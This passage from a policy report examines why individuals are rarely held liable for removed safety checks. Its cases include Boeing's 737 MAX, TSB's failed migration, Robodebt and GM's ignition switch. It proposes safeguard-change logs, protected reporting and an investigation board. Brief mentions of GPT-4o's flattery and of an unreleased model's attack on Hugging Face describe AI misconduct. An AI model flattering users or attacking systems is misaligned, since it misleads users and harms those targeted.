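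O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. A lawyer for the victims' families, writing in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), says the judge thought the deal was not in the public interest but concluded he had no legal basis to block it. The families appealed. The Fifth Circuit ruled in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately and that the court had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. In May 2026, the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

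Prosecutors can file the charge again if Boeing breaks the latest deal. But more than seven years after the second crash, no court has convicted Boeing or anyone who worked there over the MAX.

### The suit against Boeing's directors

Shareholders took legal action against more senior people at the company than prosecutors did. They brought a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue a company's leaders on the company's behalf. Under Delaware law, directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to monitor the company's most important risks, or if they knowingly ignore signs of serious trouble.

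In September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed claims against Boeing's directors to proceed but dismissed those against its officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. The missing safeguard was the board's own monitoring of aircraft safety. The directors later agreed to what JD Supra called a "staggering" settlement of $237.5 million.

The directors did not necessarily pay much of the settlement themselves, because insurance usually covers such cases. The money goes to the company, because the shareholders sued on its behalf. The directors settled before a trial could establish what they had known.

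### A personal fine for TSB's chief information officer

A British regulator penalised a senior manager personally over a failed computer migration at TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers. TSB moved its systems to a new platform in April 2018. Online, mobile, telephone and branch services failed almost immediately, and all 550 branches had problems. It took more than six months to restore normal service to some customers.

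According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's notice to Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, the bank had planned to move in November 2017 but postponed, partly at his urging, and adopted a new plan with a strong emphasis on testing. Work soon fell behind, and TSB departed from critical parts of the testing to stay on schedule.

The regulator fined Abarca for a related but different failure. The bank relied on SABIS, a supplier in the same parent group, to build and run the platform. Two weeks before the move, SABIS wrote that it was confident the platform was ready, although some tests were unfinished. Its letter also cited assurances it had received or expected from its own suppliers, which the regulator found were partly "statements of good intention or expectation". Abarca vouched for SABIS's readiness without checking whether SABIS had examined these assurances critically,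 and the board never received the letter.

Abarca's penalty was £116,600, reduced to £81,620 because he settled early. TSB had already been fined £48.65 million and had paid customers £32.7 million, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*.

### How the senior managers regime works

The regulator could fine Abarca because of Britain's senior managers regime, which took effect for banks in March 2016. The Independent's *Bank of England fines former TSB executive over 2018 IT meltdown* explains that it was a response to the 2008 financial crisis, meant to make top bankers more accountable. It has three main steps:

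1. The bank gives each important area of its business to a named senior manager.
2. A written statement sets out what that manager is responsible for.
3. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can penalise the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it.

Abarca's statement made him responsible for designing and managing the migration, and TSB's risk register named him as the owner of the risk that the migration would cause "operational instability". TSB had recorded these responsibilities two years before the failure, whereas investigators had to use emails to reconstruct who was responsible for what at Boeing.

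The regulator had to show only that Abarca's conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his job, not that he was dishonest or knew the platform would fail. It accepted that he and TSB had always intended to wait until the platform was ready. Because he settled, no tribunal tested the regulator's judgement of his conduct.

The regime produces few quick results. In April 2022, six years after the regime began, the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers, according to the law firm Macfarlanes. Any of these may end without a penalty.

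### The six people referred over Robodebt

The Australian government has paid for Robodebt several times, with money from taxpayers rather than from the officials who designed the scheme. In June 2021 a federal judge, Bernard Murphy, approved a settlement that included A$112 million in compensation, on top of refunds and cancelled debts. The royal commission's evidence later helped the claimants reopen the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

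The royal commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter of its report. The anti-corruption body at first declined to investigate. An inspector then found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and it reconsidered. It published its findings in March 2026:

| Person | Position | What the royal commission found | Anti-corruption finding |
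|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell | Manager at Human Services | Helped word a Cabinet proposal that hid the averaging | Corrupt: misled Social Services officials in 2015 |
| Serena Wilson | Senior official at Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | Corrupt: misled or tried to mislead the Ombudsman |
| Catherine Halbert | Senior official at Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | Not corrupt |
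| Annette Musolino | Chief lawyer at Human Services | Dishonestly withheld legal advice, then overstated the case for averaging | Not corrupt |
| Kathryn Campbell | Head of Human Services | Knowingly involved in misleading Cabinet; tried to keep the scheme's unlawfulness from the Ombudsman | Not corrupt |
| Scott Morrison | Social services minister | Allowed Cabinet to be misled | Not corrupt |

Withnell told Social Services officials that the scheme would not use income averaging, although he knew and intended that averaging would be central to it. Wilson relied on such assurances in 2015. When she later discovered that Human Services was averaging incomes, she defended the scheme to the Ombudsman instead of explaining what had happened.

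Both findings concern lies about the scheme, not the decision to drop the compliance officers' checks. The charges against Boeing and Forkner similarly concerned what they told the FAA. The anti-corruption body did identify one missing safeguard, competent and independent legal advice, which it concluded would very likely have kept the scheme from going ahead without a change in the law. It did not treat the failure to get that advice as corrupt in itself, and remarked that serious maladministration is often not corruption.

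The anti-corruption body's reasoning on Morrison differs sharply from the royal commission's. The scheme was one of 51 proposals in his portfolio's budget submission. Ministers on the Cabinet committee met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks, and worked mainly from the finance department's summaries. The anti-corruption body reasoned that if Morrison had asked why the proposal no longer needed legislation, officials would probably have told him that they now understood the law better. It also accepted his evidence that he had never asked officials to avoid legislation. Morrison (2026) said in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that the report cleared him of misleading Cabinet.

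This fairly describes how little a busy minister may notice. But it also means a minister's signature was a weak safeguard, because the minister was not expected to recheck what the department had certified.

### Payments and a resignation in Michigan and the Netherlands

In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that people whom MiDAS had wrongly accused of fraud could seek damages from the state for violations of their right to due process under Michigan's constitution. The state agreed that October to pay $20 million.

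In federal court, claimants also sued contractors that had worked on MiDAS, along with individual officials. In that kind of suit, claimants have to prove that the system treated people unfairly and show what each defendant did to cause it.

The Dutch government took political responsibility for the childcare benefits affair by resigning in January 2021. An election was only two months away, and the prime minister, Mark Rutte, stayed in office after his party won the most seats. The state offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim.

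The Dutch finance ministry reported its tax authority to prosecutors in 2020. Prosecutors declined to bring a case because Dutch law gives the state immunity from prosecution and they had found no evidence of crimes by individual officials.

### Why blame seldom reaches the decision

Even when an investigator has traced an accident to a decision, several obstacles can keep a court from punishing anyone for it.

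Many people often shared in the decision. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who used the Therac-25 to illustrate this "problem of many hands". With Robodebt, Cabinet relied on the finance department's summaries, Morrison relied on Social Services, and Social Services relied on Human Services. All of them could say, with some truth, that they had trusted someone else to check. The senior managers regime is meant to solve this problem by naming the responsible person in advance.

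Investigators may also lack records or witnesses. The royal commission found that Campbell had told a consultant from PwC not to deliver a written report on the scheme. The anti-corruption body demanded that the department and PwC hand over any record of such an instruction. PwC provided eight documents, but none mentioned it. The anti-corruption body also attributed Withnell's conduct partly to unreasonable pressure from Malisa Golightly, a more senior official who died before the royal commission began.

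A gap in the records usually helps the accused in a criminal trial, but it hurt the directors in the Boeing shareholders' suit. According to Weil (2021), the company had already handed over its board's documents, and the judge inferred that if those documents didn't show the directors had monitored safety, no such evidence existed.

Immunity can protect individuals as well as states. Forcing witnesses to answer questions can help an inquiry discover who made a decision, but it can also make that person harder to convict. Prosecutors cannot use key admissions that the anti-corruption body obtained this way. The body judged the remaining evidence too weak to prove a crime by Withnell or Wilson, so it referred neither for prosecution. A Robodebt victim who had lost A$11,500 called the outcome "grossly disappointing" in Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* (2026).

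The largest obstacle is often proving what someone knew or intended. The cases had very different requirements:

| Person | What the other side had to prove | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Recklessness | Guilty plea |
| Forkner | Intent to defraud | Acquittal |
| Boeing's directors | Bad faith in overseeing safety | Settlement |
| Abarca | Failure to take reasonable steps | Fine |
| Withnell and Wilson | Dishonesty, as more likely than not | Corruption findings, no prosecution |

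The table's five rows are too few to establish a rule, but the results are roughly what one would expect if intent is hardest to prove. People who remove a check rarely want anyone to be harmed. They usually believe, as Boeing's engineers did, that another safeguard will work, and that belief is a good defence to a fraud charge even if it is careless.

Murphy made a similar point when he approved the first Robodebt settlement. He thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful. He wrote that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

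### The case against punishing individuals

Prosecutors may punish the wrong person. Richard Reed, a former FAA engineer who had worked on certifying the MAX, told AviationPros that Forkner was "certainly not innocent" but was "a small tooth on a small cog". The Volkov Law Group's *Boeing Technical Pilot Acquitted on Criminal Charges from 737 Max Safety Scandal* criticises prosecutors for pursuing a fairly junior employee while senior officers and directors escaped prosecution. The imbalance arises partly because the employee who deals with the regulator leaves messages that a jury can read, whereas an executive may have seen only a summary.

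That objection is weaker against the British regime, which starts with senior managers. But naming one person can still be misleading. Abarca and another senior manager shared responsibility for TSB's compliance with the outsourcing rules, and the bank as a whole had chosen the schedule.

Personal liability can also make managers too cautious. A company can be right to drop a check that costs more than the harm it prevents. But a manager who might be fined after an accident, and who gains nothing from the saving, has a strong incentive to keep it. At the swimming pool, that manager would leave the sensor comparison switched on even if attendants had begun to ignore it.

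Managers can also protect themselves with paperwork. Abarca had a letter from the supplier, and a nervous successor might ask for more letters. The regulator tried to discourage this by fining him for relying on assurances he had not examined. Whether the fine works depends on how closely regulators look at the testing behind the documents.

These are reasons to choose the standard and the person carefully, but they do not justify leaving all the responsibility with the operator, who may be the person least able to change the design. If Arizona had had a regime like Britain's before the Tempe crash, Uber would have had to name a senior manager, probably its head of operations, as responsible for the safety of its test cars. Arizona would also have needed rules for safe testing, because the British duty is to prevent breaches of existing requirements. A regulator could then have asked what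 that manager did to make sure one operator could safely do two jobs, without having to prove that anyone at Uber expected a pedestrian to die.

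## Does the threat of liability keep these decisions off the record?

A company that expects lawsuits has a reason to write less down, because an injured person can use a written record of why it dropped a check to prove that it knew of the danger. In a US lawsuit, the claimant can usually get that record through discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents that the other requests. An investigator can also use the record to help prevent the next accident.

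### McGregor's argument

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, hoping that companies and governments would build and share collections of their own. Few have, and McGregor explains why in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026). Companies understand their own failures best, but an incident record documents harm, which a claimant must prove to win damages. A frank account of what caused the harm is even more useful to the claimant's lawyers. McGregor thinks the legal risk is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending.

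Ezell and colleagues likewise warn that uncertainty about liability can discourage full reporting. But McGregor is arguing from experience, and companies have other reasons for silence, such as embarrassment and the cost of staff time. His argument is also mainly about sharing records. A company that kept good records but showed them to nobody would frustrate outsiders, though its own engineers could still learn from them.

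### Evidence from General Motors and from cyberattacks

General Motors (GM) took 11 years to act on a faulty ignition switch that could slip out of position and cut a car's power. The company hired a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out why. ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* describes a 2008 presentation he found that advised staff to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". Some employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any, according to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*.

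Valukas could not identify any decision-maker, although his team had more than 41 million documents and 350 interviews to draw on, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*. Fear of lawsuits only partly explains this, because the problem had also passed through many committees.

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) provides broader evidence from cyberattacks, based on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others who deal with security breaches. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in under 5% of cases.

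A 2020 ruling that made written reports legally riskier provides a rough test. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give claimants an investigator's report on a data breach. One lawyer said about 75% of his cases had produced a written report before the ruling and at most 25% did afterwards. This is one person's estimate, but several other lawyers also said the ruling had made them more reluctant to ask for reports.

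Lawyers particularly disliked written recommendations. One worried about a client who received nine recommendations, adopted three, and then had another breach that one of the other six would have prevented. Lawyers were also more willing to ask for a report when the company had good security, so the written record leaves out many of the worst failures.

The interviews suggest that the threat of liability has much less effect on records that companies make before a breach, such as security assessments. Some lawyers softened the language, and one told investigators to leave a damning assessment in draft. But most interviewees thought the benefits of finding weaknesses early outweighed the legal risk.

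Schwarcz and colleagues caution that interviews cannot establish how common these practices are. Some of the lawyers also had a commercial reason to stress confidentiality, because it helped them keep control of investigations. With those limits, the evidence supports McGregor's claim better for post-mortems than for design records. But the threat of liability might discourage records of dropped checks more than it discourages security assessments, because a note explaining why a company accepted a weakness brings less immediate benefit than an assessment, which helps the company find weaknesses even if nobody sues.

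### The case for letting claimants see the records

If the law kept these records secret, companies would have less reason to keep their checks. The check in the earlier example costs $200,000 a year and prevents $500,000 of expected harm. If victims who sue can prove their case 80% of the time, dropping the check adds $400,000 a year to the company's expected damages, so keeping it saves money. If secret records cut the victims' success rate to 30%, the added damages fall to $150,000, and the company saves money by dropping the check.

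Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that the threat of liability may deter carelessness substantially, even though most breaches never reach court. Victims of AI harms already have trouble getting evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harms can be hard to trace to specific design choices, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk.

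A record can also protect the company. If engineers removed a check because it caused more accidents than it prevented, their note from the time is the best evidence that they acted reasonably. Having no record can count against it. In a case against Boeing's directors, a judge inferred from the lack of documents that they had not monitored safety. Under the EU's new product liability rules, a company that fails to disclose court-ordered evidence may face a presumption that its product was defective.

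### What existing protections cover

US law protects several kinds of safety information, but each protection has limits:

| Protection | What it protects | What a claimant can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on using NTSB reports in damages suits | The safety board's report, including its finding of probable cause | The company's own records, witnesses and, in many courts, investigators' factual findings |
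| NASA's confidential aviation reports | The reporter's identity; the reporter's position in most disciplinary cases | The airline's records, the reporter's own testimony |
| Rule on later repairs | A company from having its repair used to prove fault or a defect | The repair as evidence on other disputed points, such as feasibility; any change made before the accident |
| Lawyer–client privilege and related rules | Requests for legal advice; documents prepared for an expected lawsuit | The underlying facts, ordinary business records |

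Section 1154(b) of title 49 of the US Code bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in a civil suit for damages over a matter the report mentions. A neighbouring provision lets courts admit unpublished cockpit or vehicle recordings, but only under seal.

Courts differ in how they treat the NTSB's factual findings. CSH Law's *What Information From an NTSB Report Is Admissible Evidence in Court* says that at most the factual portions of a report are admissible. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which a federal court in Washington state excluded a report and parts of an expert's statement that relied on it, despite an argument that the facts were admissible.

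If Elaine Herzberg's family had taken Uber to trial, they could not have shown the jury the NTSB's conclusion that Uber had assessed risk poorly. They could have made the same case by demanding Uber's records, questioning its engineers and hiring an expert. The ban on showing juries the NTSB's conclusions therefore leaves Uber's original decisions open to challenge, but claimants must pay to repeat part of the investigation.

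Federal Rule of Evidence 407, the rule on later repairs, also stops claimants from using a repair to prove that a product needed a warning, according to Justia's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures*. But the rule only limits what a jury can hear and doesn't restrict what a claimant can obtain in discovery. Many courts have held that it covers the repair but not the investigation that led to it, so a frank post-mortem may still reach the jury.

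### NASA's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles Airport hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake there six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes the reporting system that followed in 1976.

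The FAA pays for the system but asked NASA to run it. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA expected people to be less willing to report to an agency that could punish them. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, and the FAA generally cannot use a report to discipline whoever sent it. This protection does not cover accidents or criminal offences.

NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts. The volume of reports is good evidence that people will describe their own mistakes when they trust the recipient. NASA accepts that no one can know how many accidents the reporting system has prevented.

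NASA does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online* page, so they can draw attention to a hazard but not prove a cause. They also come from individuals, not companies. More than half of the 8,846 reports that arrived in February 2026 were from airline and air taxi pilots, and NASA's published breakdown has no category for aircraft designers or managers. A pilot could have reported that a 737 MAX was behaving strangely, but would not have known that Boeing had removed a condition from the plane's software. An AI version would need reports from engineers and testers as well as users.

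### Duties to keep records and protection for staff who speak up

The EU's AI Act instead requires companies to prepare technical documentation before they sell a high-risk AI system in the EU, and to keep that documentation for ten years afterwards. It must explain the main design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, and relevant changes over the system's life. Regulators can demand the documentation, but the public cannot. The EU has delayed its high-risk rules, including this one, until at least December 2027.

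Developers of general-purpose models already have a similar duty to document their design choices and reasons. The duty would help an investigator less with an incident like the one at Hugging Face, because it applies to models a company puts on the market, and an unreleased model carried out most of that attack. A developer could also describe its final design accurately without mentioning a check it dropped during development.

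California's SB 53 protects some employees who know what the written record leaves out. Developers of the most advanced models may not punish employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting certain dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can address the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

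These conditions exclude many relevant people and decisions. An engineer outside the risk team who sees a colleague switch off monitoring may not qualify for protection, and a missing check that could kill one person falls below the threshold. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about weak monitoring might have qualified, depending on their jobs and how much harm they feared. SB 53 does not protect someone who takes a warning to a journalist.

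### A log of every safeguard change

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies keep a complete, time-stamped record of changes to an AI system, including changes to safeguards and approvals to deploy it. Companies would record changes as they happen and store the records so that anyone can detect tampering, which would make it hard to change the stated reason for a decision after an accident. But the guidelines apply only once a system is in use, so they wouldn't cover decisions about internal tests like OpenAI's.

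A log would be more useful for tracing decisions if it also gave each change an owner, a reason and an expected effect. The entry below shows how Uber might have recorded its removal of the second operator from its test cars:

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Autumn 2017 | NTSB report |
| Safeguard | Second operator in each test car | NTSB report |
| Change | Removed; the driver now records events too | NTSB report |
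| Reason | A tablet makes recording easier, and Uber can run more cars | NTSB report |
| Owner | Name and job of the manager who approved the change | Not in the NTSB's account |
| Remaining protection | The driver's attention and Uber's restricted braking; Volvo's braking is off | NTSB report, for the time of the crash |
| Expected effect | Nobody else in the car can notice that the driver has looked away | Invented |
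| How to check | Review a random hour of each driver's video every week | Invented |
| When to reverse it | Reviewers catch three drivers using phones within three months | Invented |
| Next review | Three months after the change | Invented |

The last rows could have made a difference before the crash. Uber caught 18 operators using phones in the 11 months to February 2018, or about five every three months. At that rate, it would probably have reached the entry's limit before March 2018. Almost any limit would have made somebody compare the number of violations with the reason for the change, although a good limit is easier to pick with hindsight.

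The entry would also have helped Herzberg's family in court. Some managers would therefore leave "expected effect" vague, as GM's staff learned to avoid the word "defect". A legal duty to keep a log would reduce that temptation, because a company could no longer avoid creating evidence by not keeping one, and its rivals would have to keep one too. Regulators would need to read a sample of entries to discourage empty ones.

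A log also misses changes that nobody recognises as affecting a safeguard. When Knight Capital moved its counting function in 2005, an engineer might have logged an ordinary software change without realising that it disabled a check in Power Peg. A log would also omit any safeguard that nobody had considered.

### Protected reports to a regulator

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that reporting systems can reveal new kinds of danger without a regulator having to list them in advance. It also suggests asking for more documentation for more severe incidents, which would limit the work of reporting. To get candid answers about causes, lawmakers would have to decide how much of a report to keep from claimants.

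US cybersecurity law already limits the legal risk of sharing some information with the federal government. Schwarcz and colleagues think this protection is too narrow and does not encourage companies to investigate breaches properly or write down what they find. They propose protecting the analysis a company does after a breach, even if the company shares it with regulators or insurers, while requiring the company to publish standard facts about what happened. They would not protect records from before the breach, because they found little evidence that legal fears distort those records and worry that secrecy would make it harder to hold careless companies to account.

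The same division would suit records about removed safeguards. A regulator could receive a frank post-mortem that claimants could not use in court, while both would still have access to the log entry from before the accident. Lawmakers would have to word the protection carefully, or companies would try to move ordinary records into protected reports.

McGregor advises starting with security incidents, because governments have long collected such data and companies find it less threatening. That approach would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not GPT-4o's flattery or a wrongful benefit debt. He sees promise in H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, which would define the different kinds of AI incident and create a path to federal reporting.

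His advice to companies is riskier. He suggests that in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. Engineers could then receive an instruction without the reason for it, and a later team could remove the check because nobody knew what it was for. Investigators of cyberattacks told Schwarcz and colleagues that lawyers often garbled technical recommendations when relaying them, and compared the process to a game of telephone.

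### An investigation board

CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes an independent investigation agency. If the agency had the NTSB's power to compel evidence, it could obtain records that OpenAI's invited reviewers did not have, such as the emails and meeting notes behind the restart on 7 July. Congress could also keep the agency's reports out of damages suits, as it does with the NTSB's, while leaving the company's own records open to claimants.

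A board would need staff who understand very different systems, from benefit software to AI agents, and a clear rule for choosing cases. It would also need to start quickly, before companies delete short-lived activity records. It is the most expensive of the three proposals and the hardest to set up if companies resist giving up documents.

It would also depend on the log. Valukas had GM's cooperation and millions of documents but still could not establish who had made the decisions. A board with legal powers could question the people involved under oath, but years later they might not remember why they had dropped a check.
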